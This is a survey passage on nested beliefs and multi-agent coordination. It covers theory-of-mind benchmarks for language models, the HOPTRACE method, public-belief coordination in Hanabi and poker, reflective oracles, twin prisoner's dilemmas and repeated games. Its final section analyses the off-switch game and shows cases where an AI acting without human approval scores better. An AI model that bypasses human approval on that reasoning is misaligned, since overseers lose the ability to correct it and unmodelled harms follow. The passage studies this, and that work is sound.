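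Small errors in the payoffs can change an agent's label. Suppose the designer thinks an agent loses 2 points by acting alone or on a cancelled task, but the actual loss is 1.7. The true threshold is then 1.7/2.7, or about 0.63, instead of 2/3. In the two-log example with 80% accuracy, the designer would predict that an agent whose log reads "live" must wait, because 0.64 is below 2/3. With the correct payoffs, the agent might act.

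A new game generally requires a new automaton. If the designer adds the "urgent" state from earlier, in which acting is best whatever the partner does, some types will have acting as their only remaining option, and the old automaton has no node for those types. A representation that keeps agents' beliefs may work better for agents that move between many games.

The designer must also be confident that the agents choose best replies and assume the others do the same. If B might be naive, or A might think that B is, the elimination rounds no longer describe what the agents can do. To apply the automaton to a particular agent, the designer must know the probabilities the agent assigns to the states and its partner's labels, including any correlation between them.

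Finally, the designer must want predictions based on ICR. Equilibrium behaviour may depend on correlations that the labels omit, such as those created by a shared status light that signals when to act. Interim independent rationalizability, a stricter rule, may also need more detailed labels, and it remains open whether finitely many descriptions at each level would suffice. The proof for the automaton assumes finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover agents that choose a continuous quantity such as a price or speed.

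## How well language models track nested beliefs

Designers who want to use these representations with language-model agents need to know how many layers of belief the models can follow. Researchers usually test this with short stories and questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", which asks about Amy's second-order belief. These tests cover higher orders of belief than the coordination experiments described earlier, in which agents had theory-of-mind orders of at most 2.

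Language models seemed to do well on early tests of tracking beliefs. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports a well-known comparison in which GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults on true-or-false statements about seven stories. At the highest order, GPT-4 scored 92.9% and adults 82.1%, although the difference was not statistically significant. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Tomer Ullman had already challenged such claims in 2023 by slightly changing false-belief stories so that the character no longer had a false belief.

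GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more recent objection, that many questions with several layers of belief can be answered without distinguishing the layers.

### Effective order

Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake go into the cupboard, and each can see the others watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but a single event settles all of them, so anyone can answer correctly by ignoring the names and saying where the cake is.

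To find a question's effective order, take the names one at a time: Amy, then Amy and Ben, then Amy, Ben and Carol, and so on. For each of these chains, find the latest event that settles the belief. The effective order is the number of different events found. If sⱼ is the event for the first j names in a question with k names, then

r = the number of different events among s₁, …, sₖ,

which is at most k. In the story above, r is 1.

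The same question can have effective order four in a different story:

| Event | What happens | Where the cake is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four see the cake together | Table |
| 2 | Dan has left, and the other three move the cake | Fridge |
| 3 | Carol has left too, and Amy and Ben move it | Oven |
| 4 | Ben has left too, and Amy moves it while Dan secretly watches through the window | Cupboard |

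Amy thinks the cake is in the cupboard (event 4) and thinks Ben thinks it is in the oven (event 3). She thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge (event 2). The answer to the full question depends on event 1, so it is "the table".

If Dan had not secretly looked, he would still believe the cake was on the table, and a respondent who ignored everyone but Dan would answer correctly. A high effective order therefore does not rule out every shortcut.

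### Shortcuts in existing tests

You et al. calculated the effective order of questions at the highest published level of three benchmarks, using the logs of the programs that generated the stories.

| Benchmark | Layers | Questions | Mean effective order | Questions that need every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

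Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have effective order four. Of the layers that collapse in Hi-ToM, 54% do so because an added character saw the same event as a character already in the chain. Another 33% collapse because the characters saw different things but the object did not move in between. In the remaining 13%, one remark settles several layers at once. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual final location.

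You et al. also checked the test used by Street et al. They used a language model to identify the relevant events because the handwritten stories have no logs. Street et al. count the respondent as a layer, so their sixth order is lower by the usual count. The statements at that level have a mean effective order of 2, and no statement in the test exceeds 3. GPT-4's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it could track four or five separate perspectives.

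### Results when every layer matters

You et al. built a benchmark, HOPTOM, by deciding who saw what before writing each story. It has 1,000 certified questions, at orders one to five, whose effective order equals their number of layers, and 800 control questions that allow some kind of shortcut. Respondents write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

The four models tested were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They answered without extended thinking. Twenty people also answered questions on three of the stories.

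| Order | Mean of four models | GPT-6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% | 11.7% |

The slight rise in accuracy at order five may be an artefact. The deepest layer of a certified question depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that simply names an early location may answer correctly.

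The comparison between GPT-6 Sol and people in the last two columns is unfair because the participants could not reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the full text. Street and colleagues found that keeping the story on screen made no significant difference to people's answers, but their stories were only about 200 words long and had fewer perspectives to separate. At fourth order, people in You and colleagues' study scored 41.7% on the control questions, so they did much better when a shortcut was available.

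The models' scores depend heavily on how the models are tested. With extended thinking, direct answers average 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Offering seven possible answers raises Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4% across certified and control questions, but lowers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2% to 30.0%. The 20% figure is best read as the models' score when they answer immediately and without answer options. It also rests on only ten plots, each retold with different names, settings and objects.

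### What happens inside the models

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models answer first-order questions. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, which appears to work as follows:

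1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks of the character and container in question to find the matching drink's mark.
4. It uses that mark to retrieve the word for the drink.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying a model's internal activity from one story into another. In one case, they copied activity from a story whose correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story, into a story whose correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. When they copied it at one of the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The copied activity must therefore have represented "the first drink" rather than "tea". When they copied it at a later layer,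 the model answered "tea".

If the story states that one character can see the other, the model does a further lookup to retrieve information about the observed character. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, and none involved nested beliefs.

You et al. tested two other open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on nested questions. They hid one paragraph at a time from the part of the model that produces the answer. When the model was right, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question had by far the largest effect. For Qwen3, it reduced the probability of the answer by a factor of about 180,000 on average.

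Many wrong answers would be correct for a shorter question, one with fewer levels of belief. In the cake story, for example, a model might answer "the fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's are of this kind. In most of them, the answer depended on the paragraph that settles the shorter question, and hiding the paragraph that settles the question actually asked had almost no effect.

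Other experiments suggest that information about each named character goes straight to the point where the model answers, without passing through the other names. This would fit a model that looks up one piece of evidence instead of working through the chain. However, You and colleagues say the result does not rule out nested representations in between.

### HOPTRACE

HOPTRACE, the remedy proposed by You and colleagues, moves the search outside the model. A language model reads the story once and turns it into a time-ordered list of records. Each record contains a value, such as "oven", along with who had access to it, who knew about that access, and whose own belief changed. A fixed program then answers the questions.

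Access within a group is common knowledge among its members. An arrow from one group to another means that the first observes the second without being noticed. The first three events in the cake story each have a single group. Event 4 is written {Dan} → {Amy}, because Dan sees Amy but she doesn't see him. A record can also mark someone whom others wrongly believe to have received the information.

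The program searches backwards for the latest record that covers the whole chain of names. A record covers a chain if the first person is in the outermost group and each later person is in the same group as the previous one or in the next group along an arrow. Event 4 therefore covers "Dan thinks Amy thinks" but not "Amy thinks Dan thinks". For the second chain, the program goes back to event 1 and answers "the table".

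A short list of records is enough to answer questions of any depth. The group {Amy, Ben} in event 3 covers "Amy thinks Ben thinks Amy thinks Ben thinks" and any longer chain that alternates between them. The repetition works like the loops in a Kripke structure. A question's effective order can't exceed the number of records, however many names the question contains.

You et al. compared HOPTRACE with three prompting methods on the 500 certified questions about stories. The first, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model reason step by step. The other two, TimeToM and RecToM, call the model many times to reconstruct what the characters saw.

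| Method | All orders | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 55.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 54.9% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HOPTRACE | 76.6% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

HOPTRACE has no advantage at second order, where it scores 67.0% and TimeToM scores 67.5%. But it uses only about 4,200 tokens per story, compared with 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM. With extended thinking, HOPTRACE averages 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth.

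Removing the distinction between joint and one-sided access lowers the score by 23.5 points. The largest drop, 39.9 points, comes from stepping back through the characters' own beliefs instead of searching for the whole chain. Suppose a neighbour privately tells Dan between events 1 and 2 that the cake is in the garage. Stepping back from Carol's belief at event 2 to Dan's latest belief before it would give "the garage". But the right answer is still "the table", because Amy doesn't know about that conversation.

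The model seems to make the remaining errors when it reads the story. On 90 questions, replacing its records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%. The perfect score is unsurprising because You and colleagues used the same kind of record to design the benchmark. This overlap may also favour HOPTRACE in the comparison with other methods. HOPTRACE still scored highest with all four models on Hi-ToM, which other researchers built, but its lead over the best alternative was only about two points with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

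### A conflicting result

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RecToM, reports far better results for the method. RecToM constructs Amy's view of the story, then Ben's view within Amy's, and so on, until the question is just where the cake is in the last view. On 400 Hi-ToM questions, it scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. In a study by You and colleagues, RecToM scored only 67.5% on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash.

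Much of this 31-point gap probably comes from how the two teams ran the test. Scores for chain-of-thought prompting with the same model also differ by about 22 points, with 92.25% in Lei and colleagues' experiments and 70.6% in You and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Hi-ToM contains each question twice, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of the 600 questions, the two copies have different official answers. The teams also used different prompts and thinking settings, though RecToM still scored 97.25% in Lei and colleagues' tests with Gemini's thinking effort set to low.

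Even a perfect score on Hi-ToM would not show that a method can handle four separate perspectives, because few of its questions require them. RecToM's score of 45% on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions is more relevant, but You and colleagues adapted the method, and nobody has independently repeated the comparison.

### What the records cannot hold

Both HOPTRACE and RecToM give every chain of names one definite answer. Lei and colleagues prove that the views they construct satisfy the standard axioms of belief. Because each view is a single complete state, their definition also implies that a character always believes either a statement or its negation, which those axioms do not require. Unlike a Kripke structure, neither method can properly represent agent A in the lost-confirmation example, who is unsure whether B received the message.

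The records also lack probabilities, so they can't show whether A is sure enough of B to act in the joint-action game. You et al. leave uncertainty, graded trust and beliefs inferred from indirect cues to future work. The "no" answers in the muddy children puzzle are such cues.

Neural networks can represent graded beliefs about several agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences produced by simple simulated agents. For each agent, the networks stored probabilities for its hidden state in a separate part of their internal activity. Replacing the part for one agent changed the predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule required.

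In one experiment with five agents, storing the network's beliefs about each agent separately takes 40 dimensions, whereas a joint distribution over all the agents' states takes 59,048. Ehrlich and colleagues tested only the network's own beliefs about the agents, not beliefs about beliefs. The saving can disappear when the network sees only some of the agents' actions. In a two-agent example, hiding one agent's actions made the probabilities for the two agents depend on each other, and exact prediction then took about 22 dimensions instead of 8.

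## Cooperation through public information and self-prediction

An agent can sometimes predict its partner without representing a hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. If both agents have seen the same events and follow the same plan, each can work out what those events imply for everyone. If they have no shared plan, an agent can treat its partner's behaviour and its own as a process to be learned from experience. In both cases, a single probability distribution replaces the hierarchy.

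### A coordinator that sees only public events

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis set out the common-information approach in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2013). It applies to teams whose members share a goal but have different private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives agent A a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information A might have, rather than a single action, because the best action may depend on something only A knows. It does the same for B.

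The coordinator chooses these rules using a public belief, which is a probability distribution π over combinations x of the state and all the agents' private information, given the public events so far. If A publicly takes action u, the coordinator sets π(x) to 0 for every x in which A's rule does not prescribe u, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent planning problem, a POMDP in which each action is a set of rules, one for each agent. The coordinator is fictitious, so each agent does the calculation itself. Because the inputs are public, all the agents compute the same set of rules, and each applies its own rule to its private information. The method excludes no team strategy, because every such strategy amounts to choosing a set of rules for each public history.

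Suppose A and B each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and see only their own. A publicly bids or passes, and the team loses 1 point if A bids. B then says whether the two cards have the same colour, and the team earns 10 points if B is right. The public belief starts with probability 1/4 on each of the four possible deals.

| Rule for A | What A's move reveals | Chance that B is right | Expected score |
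|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | Nothing | 1/2 | 5 |
| Always bid | Nothing | 1/2 | 4 |
| Bid only on red | A's colour | 1 | 9.5 |
| Bid only on black | A's colour | 1 | 9.5 |

If the coordinator chooses "bid only on red" and A bids, the public belief becomes 1/2 for red–red and 1/2 for red–black. The coordinator then gives B the rule "say 'same' if your card is red and 'different' if it is black". If A passes instead, the coordinator gives B the opposite rule.

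The public belief acts as a common prior in which the cards are the types, so it determines beliefs of every order. Neither agent needs to calculate further layers of belief to play well.

This approach is hard to scale because the number of rules grows quickly. An agent with n possible pieces of private information and m actions has mⁿ possible rules. That is four for A's card, but almost ten million for an agent with ten possible hands and five actions. Practical systems have to approximate both the choice of rule and the public belief.

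### Hanabi and poker

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of hints and try to build a stack in each colour, from rank 1 to rank 5, for a maximum of 25 points. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) applied public beliefs to the game. A neural network used an approximate public belief to choose rules that map hands to actions, and pairs of agents trained together averaged about 24.2 points.

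Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) applied public beliefs to poker in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Their program, ReBeL, searched over situations described by the probability of each player's hidden cards. Poker players are opponents, so they don't follow a team plan. But in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent a certain average result against any opponent, even if the agent is wrong about that opponent's policy. Hanabi offers no similar protection, because a hint is useful only if the partner interprets it correctly.

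*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* describes how research on Hanabi has moved from evaluating fixed strategies to zero-shot coordination, in which agents must work with partners they have never met. Such agents may have a complete public record of the game but no shared policy for interpreting it.

### When the policy or the record is not shared

In the two-card game, "bid only on red" and "bid only on black" are equally good rules, so two developers who train their agents separately could end up with different ones. If A bids on black and B thinks A bids on red, B is wrong every time and the team averages −0.5, much worse than if A had never tried to signal.

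Suppose A thinks B interprets its bids correctly with probability q. Signalling is then worth 10q − 0.5, compared with 5 for always passing, so signalling is better only if q is above 0.55. A therefore needs a belief about B's belief about A's rule. The common-information approach removes this layer by assuming the policy is common knowledge.

An unreliable public record causes a different error. Suppose both agents use "bid only on red", but B fails to receive a bid with probability 0.1 and interprets silence as a pass. The team's average falls only from 9.5 to 9. But after a lost bid, A's card is red in A's version of the public belief and black in B's. If the game continued, the agents would interpret later moves using different public beliefs without noticing the discrepancy.

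The designer can fix this by treating the arrival of a bid as B's private information. The public belief then has to cover both the cards and what B may have received. The common record should include only events that all agents are certain to have seen and know that the others have seen. If the network loses messages, that record may be very short.

### A hint that depends on knowledge of strategies

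The finesse is a Hanabi move that relies on a partner's inference to get two cards played with one hint. Suppose player a sees that b has a playable 1 and that c, whose turn comes after b's, has a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, and b would play it. If a instead tells c about the 2, b should wonder why a gave that hint, conclude that the 1 must be in b's own hand, and play it. Player c can then play the 2.

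*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* uses sequences of names to represent what the players know about one another's strategies. The sequence ba means that b knows a's strategy, and aba means that a knows that b knows a's strategy. In the simplified game, a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1.

| Sequences that hold | Does b infer the 1 from the hint to c? | Does a know in advance that b will? |
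|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| ba only | Yes | No |
| ba and aba | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, b considers it possible that a would have given c the same hint whatever b held. In the second row, the finesse would work, but a can't safely rely on it. If b didn't make the inference, a would have wasted a hint and c might play the 2 too early.

This takes a few layers of knowledge about strategies, but some tasks require strategies to be common knowledge. In one example, two agents have exchanged their inputs, 0 and 1, and must agree on one of them. Agent a chooses the smaller one without announcing it. The choice is common knowledge between them exactly when a's strategy is. This requirement depends on defining agreement as common knowledge of the chosen value, which is stricter than requiring both agents to output the same number. In the joint-action game, by contrast, a high enough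 level of common p-belief is enough for the agents to act.

To check a statement with k nested "knows" operators, a designer needs only the sequences of up to k + 2 names. The statement "a knows that after the hint b will know about the 1" has two such operators, so sequences of up to four names are enough. For statements about common knowledge, no such limit on sequence length works. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* suggests storing a finite list of sequences together with the names of the agents whose strategies are common knowledge. Whether a computer could then check every statement about common knowledge remains open.

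### Learning to predict an agent that is learning too

Agents without a shared policy can try to learn each other's strategies. A Bayesian learner gives a prior probability to each of a set of hypotheses about its partner and updates these probabilities as it observes the partner's behaviour. Its prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the partner's actual strategy. In that case, its predictions converge to the true probabilities of future events, even if the partner's behaviour keeps changing. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the expected total prediction loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the interaction lasts. For w = 1/1,000, this is about 10 bits.

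In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this convergence to show that Bayesian agents in a repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. The result requires each agent to know its own payoffs, see every action, choose best replies to its beliefs and have a grain of truth.

The last condition is difficult to meet when both agents are learning. Suppose A and B each consider only strategies that ignore the past, such as "act with probability 0.7 in every round". Both agents change their behaviour as they learn, so neither one's strategy is among the other's hypotheses. A could add B's learning strategy to its list, but this would change A's beliefs and therefore its best replies. A's new strategy might then be missing from B's list, and adding it would change B's strategy in turn. The designer needs a set of hypotheses that already includes the strategies agents will follow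 when they reason with that set.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers a vast class of environments that programs can generate and favours those with short programs. But choosing the best action against all of these possibilities is harder than running any of the programs, so AIXI is not itself in the class. Even this vast class therefore leaves out environments that contain another AIXI agent.

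### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the other program consults the same oracle.

This looks paradoxical because a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle returns yes, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle returns no, it outputs 1, so any fixed answer is wrong.

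A reflective oracle avoids the problem because it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which equals the threshold, so the random answer is allowed. Matching pennies has a similar solution. Each player wants to outguess the other, and the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random.

An agent with access to such an oracle can choose best replies to a prior over all programs that use the oracle, and the agent is then one of those programs. Its partner can have the same prior. Each agent is then among the other's hypotheses, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

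### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this construction to agents that regard themselves as part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, which includes its partner, and treats its own choices as coming from outside what it models. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. It updates these beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations.

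Some of these agents also use the self-model to plan. At each step, such an agent predicts how it would behave after each available action, then takes the action with the best predicted result. Because the agent's past actions came from this procedure, the self-model gradually learns to predict further improvements. Under additional assumptions, even an agent that plans one step ahead eventually behaves like one that plans over an infinite horizon.

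The true universe contains A, B, B's predictions of A, and the effect of those predictions on B's behaviour. If A's prior has a grain of truth, A's predictions converge to the true course of events, which already reflects B's reasoning about A, A's reasoning about B, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues call this infinite-order theory of mind, although A does not calculate the separate layers. This convergence is guaranteed only for histories that actually occur, so A may remain wrong forever about how B would have responded to an action that A never takes.

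Meulemans and colleagues also construct a "reflective universal inductor" as an alternative to the reflective oracle, and prove that one exists. This predictor can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Updating on its own actions can change what an agent chooses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. These are the payoffs for A, and B's mirror them:

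| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| A defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose first that the agents are only similar. A assigns probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each outcome in which they differ. Under evidential decision theory, A evaluates each option by conditioning on choosing it, because its choice is evidence about B's. Under causal decision theory, A ignores this evidence because its choice has no effect on B's.

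| Decision theory | A's choice | Probability that B cooperates | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Evidential | Defect | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Causal | Cooperate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Causal | Defect | 0.5 | 2 |

If A thinks B will make the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m under the evidential calculation and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 3/4. With an exact copy, m is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Under the causal calculation, defecting is better by 1 point, whatever the probability that B cooperates.

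Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much information an agent's policy gives about the rest of its universe, which is 0.53 bits in this example. They show that a prior favouring short programs always creates some connection between the two. Describing one agent and adding "the other is a copy" takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated agents, so universes with similar agents start with a higher probability.

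Two new kinds of equilibrium describe the resulting behaviour. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also take account of the true similarities between them. Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games, but they reach an approximate embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

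### The dispute over evidential reasoning

Defenders of causal decision theory argue that A should defect because B's choice does not depend on A's. If B cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. Learning that B will probably cooperate is good news for A, but A's cooperation does not cause B to cooperate. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that, when B is an exact copy of A, this argument compares outcomes that cannot occur, because both agents make the same choice and get either 2 each or 1 each.

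When classical game theory asks what would happen if A chose differently, it holds B's policy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this can be inaccurate if the same program produces both choices. They give two reasons for using evidential reasoning in their model: it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is the right way to choose. An agent that overestimates its similarity to a partner will cooperate and may receive a payoff of 0.

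Experience may not correct the mistake either. Suppose A always cooperates because it believes B would defect if A did. A never defects, so it never tests this belief. The same problem affects ordinary Bayesian agents, which can stick with a poor policy because they wrongly expect every alternative to be disastrous.

A designer who writes one program for both copies can avoid the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning. The designer's choice causes both actions, so either kind of reasoning implies that the program should cooperate. The fictitious coordinator is in the same position because it chooses the whole team's policy in advance. The dispute matters when an agent has to choose for itself and is unsure how similar its partner is.

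### What cannot be computed

No computer can run these ideal agents exactly, because their priors depend on the length of the shortest program that generates a universe, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer. But it may never be possible to tell how close the current guess is, so an agent that has to act by a deadline can't rely on these guesses.

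An agent that only approximates the theory may also lose the grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that an agent predicting both its actions and its observations with a standard universal prior falls outside its own set of hypotheses. A language model predicts actions and observations in a similar way. Meulemans and colleagues regard their theory as an idealisation of such models, but it does not show that any particular language model has a grain of truth about a partner that is also modelling it.

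### Language models in repeated games

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) adapts Kalai and Lehrer's result to language models. Each agent samples one hypothesis about its partner's strategy, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and chooses a best reply as if that hypothesis were certainly true.

An agent that samples in this way sometimes responds to the wrong hypothesis. Kang shows that, if payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected loss is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. This bound is 0.18 if the agent assigns probability 0.9 to one strategy and 0.1 to another, and about 0.02 if it assigns 0.99 and 0.01. The agent loses nothing by being uncertain between strategies that would give it the same payoffs whatever it did next.

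Kang proves that if the agents carry out the plans they select, the continuation of play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The measure of closeness gives more weight to the near future. The proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. Each agent also needs a finite list of strategies that includes its partner's strategy, and must eventually rule out the alternatives that would affect its payoffs. A similar result holds when agents must learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations, and they never need to know their partner's payoffs.

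How far ahead an agent plans determines which equilibrium it can reach. In Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator −5. An agent that predicts only the next move always defects, because defecting gives it more whatever its partner does, so two such agents each get 0 in every round.

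An agent that considers its partner's whole strategy can do better. Suppose it thinks the partner will cooperate until the agent defects, and then defect for three rounds. Defecting now would earn the agent 5, followed by at most 0 in each of those three rounds, whereas cooperating would earn 3 in each of the four rounds. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.75, the expected total over the four rounds is about 8.2 for cooperating and at most 5 for defecting.

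Kang tested three procedures with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model: choosing an action directly with reasoning switched off, predicting the next move and replying to it, and sampling a strategy and simulating the rest of the game. Two copies of the model played each of five games 20 times, for at least 200 rounds. Kang reports that the results confirm the theory, including the prediction that one-step reasoning generally fails to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

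The tests provide limited evidence about language models acting on their own, because in the sampling procedure the model only picks the partner's strategy from a supplied list, and a separate routine simulates the possible replies. Unlike Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents, the model does not have to estimate the partner's theory-of-mind order, but someone has to write the list. Because the partner is also learning, its full strategy includes how it samples and updates. A list of simple rules such as "punish for three rounds" may not contain that strategy, which brings back the circularity that reflective oracles were meant to remove.

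It is also unclear how closely language models resemble Bayesian samplers. Kang cites two sets of experiments. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities models give often don't match their decisions, and Ge and colleagues (2026) found that choices under risk vary greatly with the prompt and the type of model. Kang takes these findings as reasons to treat language models as samplers instead of exact maximisers, but the findings also make it harder to know whether a model has stable beliefs to sample from.

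Kang's agents play against copies of themselves, but the sampling procedure does not use this similarity. It holds the partner's strategy fixed while comparing possible replies, as in causal decision theory. It can support cooperation when the partner can punish defection in later rounds, but it would defect in a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

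## Oversight and what the AI believes the overseer knows

An AI agent and the person supervising it usually each know things the other doesn't, so whether the agent should ask for approval can depend on its second-order beliefs about what the person knows.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this choice as the off-switch game. An AI can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The AI and the human receive the same payoff, and the human knows everything the AI knows. A rational human therefore decides at least as well as the AI would, so the AI loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Instead, the AI and the human each make a private observation before choosing. They play once, and waiting carries no penalty.

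### The File Deletion Game

In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the deletion code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human sees only the version, and the AI sees only the type of code. Not running the code gives a payoff of 0, and running it gives the following payoffs.

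| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

This is a small Harsanyi type space with a common prior. The AI has a legacy type and a modern type, the human has a 1.0 type and a 2.0 type, and every type assigns probability 1/2 to each of the partner's types.

Suppose the AI always waits. A human on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so they refuse. A human on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they approve. Both decisions are right for modern code and wrong for legacy code. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking, it gains 3 points on version 1.0, where the human would have refused. On version 2.0 it loses 1 point whether or not it asks, because the human would have approved.

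| Arrangement | Legacy, 1.0 | Legacy, 2.0 | Modern, 1.0 | Modern, 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI always waits | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| AI runs legacy code unasked and waits with modern code | 3 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 7/4 |
| Human sees both the version and the code | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The second row shows the best the pair can do with the information they actually have, so the AI sometimes avoids the off switch even though it wants exactly what the human wants and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues warn that avoiding the switch may still be undesirable. The payoffs in a model may not capture everything the human cares about, and an AI that bypasses the human to maximise them could cause harm that the model leaves out.

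### When better information reduces deference

Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation redundant if it gives no information about the state beyond what the human has observed. For example, the human might read a log while the AI reads a copy with random errors. They prove that if the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is one in which the AI never waits. In both cases the better-informed side can make every decision, even if it doesn't know the full state. Neither observation is redundant in the File Deletion Game.

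In a variant of the game, the AI should defer less as the human learns more, contrary to what these results suggest. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. They refuse if it starts with 1 and approve if it starts with 2. With code A, waiting is worth 3/3 = 1 on average and running the code is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3, so the AI waits. It also waits with code B, and the pair earns 1.

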